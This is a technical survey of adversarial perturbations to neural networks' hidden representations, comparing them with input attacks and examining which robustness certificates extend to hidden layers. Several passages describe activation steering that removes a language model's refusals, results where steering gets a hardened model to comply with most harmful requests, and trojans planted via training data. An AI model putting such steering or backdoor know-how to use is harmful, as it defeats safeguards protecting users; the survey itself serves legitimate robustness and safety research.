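# Adversarial attacks on hidden representations, and what input-space defences leave uncovered

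## Hidden representations and the two kinds of attack on them

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a change, usually small, to the numbers the network processes, chosen to make its output wrong. Most research on such attacks concerns changes to the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. But a network also computes many intermediate results between input and output, and an attacker with the right access can change those instead.

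### A network cut in two

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it using weights learned in training, and passes a new vector to the next layer. Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The input x consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. The output consists of ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Cut the chain after any layer and the network becomes a composition of two functions:

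f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h stands for the layers before the cut and g for the layers after it. The vector h(x) is the image's hidden representation at the cut, which many papers call an activation or a latent state. The cut can be made anywhere in the network. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, moved it through image classifiers from the input to the layer just before the final scores.

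A language model can be cut in the same way, but its text input must first be turned into vectors. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of residual blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP layer, a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth the model holds the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream, and a final step, the unembedding, converts it into scores for the next token. If the model is cut after a given block, h(x) is the set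 of residual-stream vectors at that point, one for each token, and g is the remaining blocks plus the unembedding.

Tokens are discrete, so a token such as "cat" can't be changed slightly in the way that a pixel's colour value can go from 100 to 101. In a language model, small continuous changes first become possible at the embedding, which *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) treats as the first hidden state. An attack that makes small numerical steps can therefore be applied directly to an image, but to a language model only at the embedding or a later layer.

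### Attacks on the input, and the defences against them

The modern study of the subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an early classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

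Later work mostly fixes the permitted size in advance. The permitted region is a norm ball. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable defences, defines this as the set of inputs whose distance from the original is below a radius ε. The ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so the common CIFAR-10 setting of ε = 8/255 in that norm lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

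The standard way of searching the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and full knowledge of the network. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. All values then move by a fixed step α in the harmful direction:

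x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_old))

Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image, the radius is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

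PGD can miss the worst point in the ball because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

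Their defence, adversarial training, uses the attack as a source of training data. At each training step PGD looks for a damaging version of each image, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Formally this is a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the ball:

min over weights of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the correct label. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave Mądry and colleagues 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gave 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8. The field has improved on this a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same radius reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.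 That is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on clean images, and a quarter of the test images remain open to a change of eight steps per colour value.

Accuracy under attack depends on which attacks someone ran, and a better attack can lower it. An input-level certificate proves that no input within a stated distance of x changes the prediction, whatever the attack. The prediction cannot change if the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any rival's, over all inputs within that distance, is above zero. When a method fails to certify an image, the image may have an adversarial neighbour, or the method may be too coarse to rule one out. Each certificate holds for one input, one norm and one radius.

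Many certificates use a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two points. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Suppose the output is a single score of 0.6, and its sign decides between two classes. Moving the input by less than 0.2 cannot bring the score to zero, so 0.2 is a certified radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with a constant of at most 1 and certified correct predictions on 41.2% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A separately trained model reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. The smaller radius is modest because it limits the length of the whole change to the image, and shifting one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255 uses all of it.

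If a network f is cut into two parts, g and h, the Lipschitz constant of f is at most the product of the constants of g and h. That product can be a very poor estimate. Szegedy and colleagues bounded AlexNet's eight main layers one at a time, and none of the bounds exceeded 11, but their product is almost 800,000. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee against adversarial examples, though it doesn't show that they exist. Builders of certified networks therefore constrain every layer from the start.

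### Writing into a hidden layer, or steering it from the input

Nothing described so far changes the computation inside the network. Papers use "latent" and "intermediate-level" both for attacks that change it and for attacks that do not, so the terms do not reliably indicate which kind is meant.

In a direct hidden-layer attack the adversary leaves the input as it was and adds a vector δ to the hidden representation, so that the rest of the network works on h(x) + δ:

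maximise loss(g(h(x) + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε′

where ε′ is a budget in the units of the hidden layer. PGD carries over almost unchanged. The gradient now runs back only as far as the cut, through g, and the projection returns δ to a ball around h(x). Kumari and colleagues ran exactly this attack on image classifiers.

In a feature-guided input attack the adversary changes only x, inside the usual ball, but picks the change for what it does at the hidden layer:

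maximise D(h(x + δ), h(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D measures how far, and in which direction, the hidden representation has moved. The Intermediate Level Attack of Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, is of this kind. They describe it as "perturbing intermediate layers", but what the method produces is an image. It starts from a finished adversarial image, records the displacement that this image causes at a chosen layer, and looks within the same ε for another image that causes a larger displacement in roughly the same direction. The hope is that different networks share their middle-layer features, so that an image built on one network will also fool another whose internals the attacker has never seen.

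Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, also split the network as f(x) = g(h(x)). They point out that an attacker who has found a harmful displacement at the hidden layer could make it more harmful by scaling it up, but that there may be no image within the input budget that produces the scaled-up displacement. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes directly into the layer.

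Kumari and colleagues combined both kinds in one procedure called Latent Attack. It first computes a small δ that, when added to h(x), makes g fail. It then searches for an input change μ that brings h(x + μ) as close as possible to h(x) + δ, and repeats the two steps. The first step is a direct attack on the attacker's own copy of the network. The victim receives an altered image, however, so the attack as a whole is feature-guided.

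The hidden vectors that permitted inputs can produce at a given layer form the reachable set, which is usually only part of the space. For example, if a layer ends by replacing every negative number with zero, a δ that pushes one of its coordinates below zero creates a vector that no image could have produced. This also makes the budget ε′ hard to choose. A distance between activations has no meaning for a human viewer, unlike a change of eight colour steps in an image. Kumari and colleagues measured how far ordinary adversarial images displace the activations at each layer and set the budget in proportion to the average. However, they averaged the largest displacement of any one coordinate, and the resulting ball lets all coordinates move that far at once, which is more freedom than was measured in the images. Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range that occurred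 in the current batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions. They also tried rescaling distances, because neurons differ in their typical range, but saw no clear difference in results.

When g is simple enough, the smallest successful δ has an exact formula. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) concerns a detector for instructions that an attacker has hidden in material given to a language model. The detector projects a hidden state onto a fixed unit vector and raises an alarm when the resulting score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 2.0 and a harmless text scores 1.4, the shortest δ that an adversary can add to the hidden state to set off a false alarm has length 0.6. This guarantee holds in activation space, but it does not give the number of words an attacker would have to change or show that any wording would produce the required state.

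A feature-guided attack uses the hidden layer to find an input x′. An input-level certificate covers x′ if it lies within the certified radius, in the certified norm, because the proof holds for every point in that ball, however the attack found it. A direct attack produces a hidden vector h(x) + δ, which the certificate covers only if some input in the ball maps to it. For other vectors, the certificate alone does not establish whether g is stable. Some proof methods bound g separately, and these can yield a guarantee for the hidden layer as well.

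### Three reasons to perturb hidden layers directly

Researchers have had three reasons to care what a network does with a hidden state that no input can produce. The same experimental result supports a different conclusion under each reason.

An attacker may be able to write to the hidden state directly. *LatentPoison* (2017) considers a sender who compresses data into an intermediate encoding, a receiver who decodes it, and an attacker who alters the encoding in transit. The attack learns a single perturbation that works when added to almost any encoding, so the attacker does not have to compute a new one for each message. Such a perturbation is a practical security flaw only if an outsider can alter stored or transmitted activations, regardless of whether any input could produce the altered encoding.

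A tester, by contrast, uses direct attacks to find weaknesses that input attacks miss. Kumari and colleagues did this layer by layer on classifiers adversarially trained against input attacks. The part of the network after the cut was generally less robust than the whole network. Such a result shows that g is sensitive near hidden states that real images produce, so the tester knows where to look. It does not show that a harmful image exists, and how severe the weakness appears depends on the hidden budget.

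Trainers also perturb hidden layers, to get a network that behaves better on inputs nobody foresaw. The idea dates from the start of the field. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on adversarial examples generated separately for the output of each layer, and found that those for the higher layers seemed significantly more useful than those for the input. They reported this as an initial observation and left a systematic comparison for later. Latent adversarial training (LAT), the general form of the method, keeps the min-max objective of adversarial training but moves the perturbation from the input, f(x + δ), to a hidden layer, g(h(x) + δ).

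Casper and colleagues are concerned with failures that developers cannot find by searching through inputs, and say explicitly that they are not addressing an attacker with access to the hidden layers. One such failure is a trojan, a behaviour planted in the training data that appears only when a secret trigger is present. A perturbation at a hidden layer might set off the same internal process without anyone knowing the trigger. On this view, including the unreachable states is an advantage, because it lets training cover failures for which the developer has no example. Not all such work is about security. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) uses learned perturbations to improve generalisation, and one variant periodically picks the layer where they change the loss most.

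Those who train models against hidden perturbations still measure success by how the model handles inputs. Casper and colleagues judged their models by accuracy on clean data, resistance to kinds of input attack not used in training, and whether the planted trojans still worked. A model can improve on all three measures and remain easy to break for an attacker who changes its activations directly. Resisting every hidden perturbation used in training also does not guarantee that the model will withstand a new kind of input.

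## Theory: what a proof of input robustness says about hidden layers

Suppose a classifier f, cut into h and g, has a certificate at the input x with radius ε. Every input x′ within ε of x then receives the right class. The network finds that class by applying g to h(x′), so g must be right at every hidden vector that the ball produces:

g(z) is correct for every z in h(B), where B is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

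The certificate constrains g only on h(B), the ball's reachable set. A standard verification program decides whether any input that meets a given condition produces an output specified as unsafe (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*). This search excludes hidden vectors that no permitted input produces, even those very close to h(x).

### A network with two hidden numbers

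A very small network is enough to show the gap. Its input is a single number x, and its first part copies that number into two hidden units:

h(x) = (x, x)

g(a, b) = 6a − 5b

The whole network therefore computes f(x) = 6x − 5x = x, and it predicts the positive class when the output is above zero. At x = 1 with ε = 0.5, the inputs and outputs both range from 0.5 to 1.5. Every output is positive, so the certificate holds.

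In the hidden layer, the input 1 becomes the point (1, 1). As the input goes from 0.5 to 1.5, this point moves along the diagonal from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5). Each end is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, from (1, 1), so the hidden point can move that far along the diagonal without changing class.

The decision boundary is the line 6a = 5b, and its distance from (1, 1) is

|6·1 − 5·1| / √(6² + 5²) = 1/√61 ≈ 0.13

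The shortest δ that reaches it is (−6/61, 5/61), which moves the point to about (0.902, 1.082), where 6a and 5b are both about 5.41 and the output is zero. Any further push in that direction gives the negative class. This δ is less than a fifth as long as the harmless movement along the diagonal and almost perpendicular to it.

Replacing the weights 6 and 5 with k + 1 and k, for any positive k, leaves f(x) = x and its certificate unchanged, but the distance from (1, 1) to the boundary becomes 1/√((k + 1)² + k²). For k = 1,000 that is about 0.0007. Because g is continuous, some region around (1, 1) is always safe, but the input certificate gives no lower limit on its size. Someone who can only choose x and read f(x) cannot tell these networks apart.

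An attacker can also cause a failure by combining hidden values from different inputs that are each harmless on their own. If a stays at 1, its value for the input 1, and b comes from another input z, the output is 6 − 5z, which reaches zero at z = 1.2, well inside the certified ball. Interpretability researchers routinely make such mixtures through activation patching, which copies part of one hidden state into another to see its effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that if the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r, a patch that combines one coordinate from each of two states can land r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Only box-shaped regions with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

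Hadad and colleagues can certify some mixtures of this kind. They fix the input to one part of a network, let the activations of the rest take every value that a continuous set of inputs produces, and prove that the output stays within a tolerance. In the two-number network, if a is held at 1 and b runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the output ranges from −1.5 to 3.5. The guarantee would therefore need a tolerance of at least 2.5, which is too loose to rule out a change of class. It would also cover only the values of b that inputs in the ball produce.

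### The one-way relation between Lipschitz constants

Lipschitz constants give the same result in a more general form. Write L_f, L_g and L_h for the constants of the whole network and its two parts. The product bound on the whole network then reads

L_f ≤ L_g · L_h

Kumari and colleagues conclude that making the sub-networks robust can make the whole network more robust, but that making the whole network robust need not do the same for its sub-networks. In the example, L_h is √2 and L_g is √61, so their product is about 11.05, while L_f is 1.

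Given bounds on g and h, the inequality provides a valid but weak guarantee for f. The output at x = 1 is 1, so the product certifies an input radius of 1/11.05, or about 0.09, although the true radius is 1. A bound on f does not limit L_g, because L_f = 1 only requires the product to be at least 1. L_g measures how g responds in its most sensitive direction, and h never moves the hidden point in that direction. A training method that checks only f therefore does not penalise large weights that cancel each other, as 6 and −5 do here.

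For language models, even deriving a bound for the whole network from its layers needs care. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that the standard Transformer, which nearly all of these models use, is provably not Lipschitz continuous. No finite constant holds over its whole input space, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound only if the design is modified or the inputs are restricted to a limited region.

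Their alternative, knowledge continuity, measures robustness at a hidden layer. For two inputs, they divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two hidden states, and average this ratio over pairs drawn from the data. A high average means the model's performance changes sharply between inputs it represents as similar. This avoids having to define a distance between sentences, but every hidden state in the calculation still comes from an input. In the two-number network, all those states lie on the diagonal, so the average would not measure how sensitive g is to changes that move a state off it. A hidden-layer measure that uses only states produced by inputs therefore does not cover direct attacks on that layer.

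### How much of a hidden layer can an image reach?

In some networks, an input certificate covers every sufficiently small hidden change. Suppose h maps n inputs to n hidden values and is locally invertible, so it flattens no direction completely near x. Then h(B) contains a small ball around h(x), and the certificate covers every δ inside that ball. If h keeps every distance within B at least c times its original length, the ball has a radius of at least cε. For example, h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂/100) turns an input ball of radius 0.5 into an ellipse that extends 0.5 from its centre in the first coordinate and 0.005 in the second. The certificate therefore covers hidden changes of up to 0.005 in any direction, and of up to 0.5 along the first coordinate.

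No such ball exists when the hidden layer has more numbers than the input, at least for the smooth and piecewise-linear functions that networks use. The reachable set then has zero volume, just as a line has zero area in a plane. This is common in the early layers of image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a first layer that computes 16 feature maps of 32 × 32 produces 16,384. Almost every direction in which an attacker could perturb such a layer leads immediately out of the reachable set.

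### Surjective blocks and finite prompts

A function is surjective if every point of its output space is the image of some input. Casper and colleagues note that the maps between layers are typically not surjective, and infer that real inputs cannot induce every latent state. For a layer that ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, this is plainly true. For the blocks of most current language models, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved the opposite. Such a block has the form

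block(x) = x + F(N(x))

where N is a normalisation step, which keeps the vector's length within fixed limits, and F is an attention or MLP layer. Since N(x) is bounded and F is continuous, F(N(x)) can never be longer than some number M. To produce a target y, the block needs an input with x = y − F(N(x)). The right-hand side always stays within M of y, so it maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required x. A stack of surjective blocks is surjective too, so the result extends to the whole Transformer.

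The argument depends on the added x. Jiang and Haghtalab also proved that ordinary softmax attention alone, and two-layer MLPs with the common ReLU or GELU activations, are not surjective for a non-negligible share of weight settings. To illustrate the positive result, they found input vectors for which the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written long after the model was trained.

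The two papers use different sets of inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab allow any vectors as input, and state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks made with prompts. A prompt can supply only the embeddings in the model's lookup table. Llama-2, one of the models that Casper and colleagues trained, is built from normalised blocks of the kind the theorem covers. Casper and colleagues' conclusion still holds for Llama-2, but because the supply of embeddings is limited, not because the layers fail to cover the space.

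Surjectivity over the whole space does not extend a certificate either. The theorem shows that some vector produces the state h(x) + δ, but that vector may lie far outside the certified ball around x. The theorem does reveal a risk when an attacker can overwrite embeddings, because for any state at any later block, some choice of embeddings produces it. However, the proof gives no efficient way to find that choice.

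How few states prompts reach is a matter of counting. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines the prompt set as all token sequences up to a maximum length K. With V tokens in the vocabulary, its size is

V + V² + … + V^K

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives just over a billion prompts of one or two tokens. The number of prompts grows enormously with K but stays finite, so prompts reach only finitely many points in a hidden layer's continuous space of real-valued vectors. There is a smallest distance between any two of these distinct points, and any nonzero δ shorter than that distance moves a prompt's hidden state to a point that no prompt produces. With images, a small enough δ may instead stay inside the reachable set.

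A certificate for text covers a correspondingly thin set. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a proof that no single-token substitution changes how a model classifies a 20-token prompt covers 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 altered prompts. The proof fixes g's classification at the hidden representations of those prompts and of the original, but it gives no radius around those points within which g is safe.

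### Injective does not mean that every state has a prompt

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over the random initial weights, a Transformer language model maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token, and that this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also contains an injectivity result, but only for Transformers at initialisation.

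In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single weight setting that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore avoid the set where the distance is zero with probability one, and gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into that set.

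In experiments consistent with this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying tokens one position at a time until the computed state matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error.

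The word "invertible" in their title needs qualifying, because injectivity means only that at most one prompt produces a given hidden state, and for most hidden states no prompt does. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that strict invertibility requires a function to be both injective and surjective, and that language models qualify only when restricted to real inputs.

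The theorem also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, no two sampled prompts shared a state, but at 4 bits a small number did, mostly in deeper layers. Even at higher precision, some long prompts must share a state, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token is one of about 128,000, or about 17 bits of information, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens can contain about 68,000 bits. The last token's hidden vector has 4,096 numbers, which hold only 65,536 bits at 16 bits each.

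This does little to close the gap for an attacker who can write to a whole layer. The layer holds 65,536 bits at every position, while the choice of token supplies only 17, so even on a real machine, prompts can produce only a vanishingly small fraction of the layer's possible states.

### Can a prompt imitate a steered activation?

Activation steering is the best-known way of writing to a language model's hidden states. The operator adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token position to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it stop refusing requests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting states.

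For random weights and a random steering vector, this is close to the counting argument above, since a random shift has zero probability of landing exactly on one of finitely many points. But practitioners usually compute steering vectors from the model itself, as the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts. Mishra and colleagues extended the proof to these non-random vectors, on the mild condition that the prompts within the sets vary in length and wording. They also considered a vector built to copy another prompt's state at one token position. In that case, the two sequences of states almost surely differ again at the next position.

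The theorem concerns only exact equality, so it applies equally to a steering vector one billionth as long, which would hardly change the model's output. For security, the question is whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered state for the rest of the network to respond in the same way, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover rounding, although their experiments with a 4-bit model gave similar results.

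Those experiments offer some evidence on closeness. They used three models with between half a billion and one billion parameters, and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. When given steered states, SIPIT failed to find a match at the first token every time. Choosing the nearest token at each position mostly reconstructed the original prompt, which then produced the unsteered reply. The researchers also placed up to 64 examples of compliant answers before a request. With 32 and 64 examples, the models refused less often, but their hidden states had moved further from the steered ones.

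The trial with added examples weakens any reassurance the theorem offers. It supports the claim that prompts do not reproduce steered states, but it also shows that a prompt produced similar behaviour through different states. Mishra and colleagues are right that successful steering does not prove that an equally harmful prompt exists, but it does not rule one out either.

### Is an unreachable state harmless?

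If an attacker controls only the input, it doesn't matter what g does at hidden states that no input can produce. In the two-number network, such an attacker can set only x and can't make a and b differ, so the sensitivity across the diagonal has no effect.

The objection fails when the attacker can write to the hidden state, because the certificate assumes that g receives h(x′) for some x′ in the ball. Rejecting every unreachable state would not fully stop such an attacker, who could overwrite (1, 1) with (−1, −1). The input −1 produces that state, so the check would accept it, but g would return the wrong class for the original input.

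The distance between a written state and the natural ones also doesn't indicate how much harm the written state does. In the two-number network, moving the hidden point in the direction (5, 6) leaves the output unchanged, because 6·5 − 5·6 = 0. The point (51, 61) is far from (1, 1) and well off the diagonal, but its output is still 1. Grant and colleagues call such directions the behavioural null-space, and count changes within them as harmless for most claims about what a network computes.

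They contrast this with changes that switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural states. Their example has four hidden numbers feeding three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. A total above zero means class A. The third unit computes

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

On every natural state in the example, this sum is zero or negative, so the unit outputs zero. One natural state of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the difference between the average states of the two classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two remain at zero, so the decision changes to class A through a unit that no natural state activates. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state still gives class A in one context but a third class in another. Testing a hidden change on a few inputs therefore cannot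 show that it is harmless.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They set the threshold of each added unit above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced, so the models' decisions on those prompts stayed the same. Then they altered hidden states directly, and on a task about choosing "he" or "she" they used an automated search to find effective changes. In the models where the planted pathways pushed single units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes got most of their effect from those pathways. On the same task, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

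These pathways were planted, and a pathway that is inactive on a set of benchmark prompts may still be active on others. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes relied on units outside their normal range. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, and Liu and Chen treat these as candidates for further study. Their check can also miss a pathway in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

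For models in use, the practical difference is what the attacker can reach. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text attack, as measured by matching phrases in its replies, but with 91% when they steered its activations.

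## Theory: certificates that do extend to hidden layers

An input certificate guarantees g's behaviour only on the reachable set, but the proof behind it often covers more than that. The exact reachable set is hard to compute, so most verifiers replace it with a larger, simpler region, called a relaxation, and prove g correct on all of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the relaxation may include activations that no input can produce, but must include every reachable one for the proof to be valid. A successful proof also covers the added activations, so an attacker who writes one of them into the hidden layer cannot change the class. Methods vary greatly in how many activations they add and where.

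### Interval bounds cover a whole box

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every hidden value. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) gives the rule for one layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. The lower limit does the reverse. IBP then applies the activation function to both limits. This is valid for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end of the network, IBP checks that the correct class's score stays higher than every other class's.

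At the cut between h and g, the limits form a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. The rest of the calculation uses only this box, not the inputs that led to it. The proof therefore covers every point in the box, including any those inputs can't reach, but no point outside it.

The two-number network from the previous section, h(x) = (x, x) and g(a, b) = 6a − 5b, shows what this costs. At x = 1 with ε = 0.5, each hidden number gets the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and the lower limit of the output is

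6 · 0.5 − 5 · 1.5 = −4.5

The proof fails even though the output never falls below 0.5 for permitted inputs, because IBP loses the information that a and b are always equal.

This failure is a false alarm for an input certificate but correct for a hidden-layer certificate, because the box contains the point (0.5, 1.5), where g outputs −4.5, and an attacker who can write to the layer can put the hidden state there. The lower bound on the output is 6(1 − ε) − 5(1 + ε) = 1 − 11ε, so the proof succeeds only when ε is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Below that threshold, the certificate also covers simultaneous changes of up to ε in both hidden numbers. With weights k + 1 and k in place of 6 and 5, the threshold becomes 1/(2k + 1). IBP can therefore distinguish between networks that compute the same function of x.

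Training with interval bounds penalizes this weakness, because large weights that cancel each other make the bounds loose. Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, trains networks to lower both the interval bound on the loss and the loss under an actual attack at the same time. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, their best network classified 47.1% of clean test images correctly, and IBP verified 33.4%. Fan and Li present the 33.4% as a result about inputs, but each of those proofs also covers a box at every hidden layer.

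The propagation fixes the size of that box, and the box can be flat. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every permitted input gets the interval [0, 0], so raising its value even slightly takes the hidden state out of the box. A verifier can avoid this by choosing the box first. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates, which are regions at a hidden layer on which the verifier has already proved the rest of the network correct. When the region for a new query fits inside a template, the verifier can stop there. Templates are meant to save time, and the same one can serve different inputs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that templates are usually boxes because checking whether one box contains another is very fast. A template is itself a hidden-layer certificate, because the proof holds for every state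 inside it regardless of the input.

### Why backward bounds do not carry over

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, works backwards from the output to the input. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines that are valid within the unit's limits. Suppose the sum y entering a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3. In that range, the unit's output is never above the line 0.75(y + 1), and never below any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input, w·x + c, that never exceeds the true output. The smallest value of this function over the input ball has a simple formula:

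output ≥ w·x + c − ε‖w‖

Here x is the centre of the ball, and the norm of w is the dual of the ball's norm (for an ℓ2 ball, also ℓ2).

In the two-number network, substituting a = x and b = x into 6a − 5b gives x. The bound at x = 1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so CROWN certifies the input, and would do so for any radius below the true one of 1. It succeeds because it keeps track of the fact that a and b come from the same x. For the same reason, the proof covers only points where a = b, which excludes the harmful point (0.5, 1.5).

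In ReLU networks, CROWN's two bounding lines can leave space between them, and the proof also holds for hidden values in that space. But if a unit is active for every permitted input, both lines coincide with the function. A CROWN certificate may therefore contain no ball around h(x), however small. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018) takes the worst case over a convex region around the reachable activations. The proof covers that whole region, but a tighter region excludes more of the states that an attacker could write directly into the hidden layer.

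CROWN can still certify a hidden layer if the verifier runs it on g alone, treating h(x) as the input and choosing a hidden radius ε′. In the example, the bound becomes 1 − ε′√61, which is positive for ε′ below 1/√61 ≈ 0.128, the exact distance to the decision boundary. This requires a separate run, which few users of input certificates have a reason to do.

### Lipschitz constants give a radius at each layer

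A Lipschitz proof that bounds the layers separately also yields a hidden-layer certificate. In the two-number network, g's constant of √61 gives the exact hidden radius of 0.128. Dividing this by h's constant of √2 gives the input radius of about 0.09 from the previous section, far below the true value of 1. IBP gives almost the same input radius. Both methods require g to be safe in every direction around h(x), so g's weakness across the diagonal limits the input radius they can certify.

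Networks built for this kind of proof avoid most of the loss. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so does the part of the network after any cut, and the ℓ2 radius certified for the input also holds at every hidden layer. Hu and colleagues build their networks from orthogonal weights, which preserve lengths, and an operation that shifts features across the image without stretching distances. For the ImageNet images they certify at a radius of 36/255, therefore, no change shorter than about 0.14 at any one hidden layer alters the prediction. If an attacker changes several layers at once, the prediction is safe as long as the lengths of the changes add up to less than the radius.

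The check also takes only a single forward pass and no external algorithm, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, points out. Of the certificates considered here, this one carries over most completely to direct attacks, although 0.14 is as modest a budget inside the network as at the input.

### COLT: training on unreachable points

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduces COLT, a training method that combines a verifier and an adversary. The verifier computes a convex region containing every hidden state that an input ball can produce, along with extra points that no input in the ball produces. The adversary searches this region for a latent adversarial example, which is a point where the proof fails, and COLT trains the network to handle that point correctly. The search resembles latent adversarial training, except that COLT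 derives its region from the input ball, whereas latent adversarial training usually searches a ball with a chosen radius.

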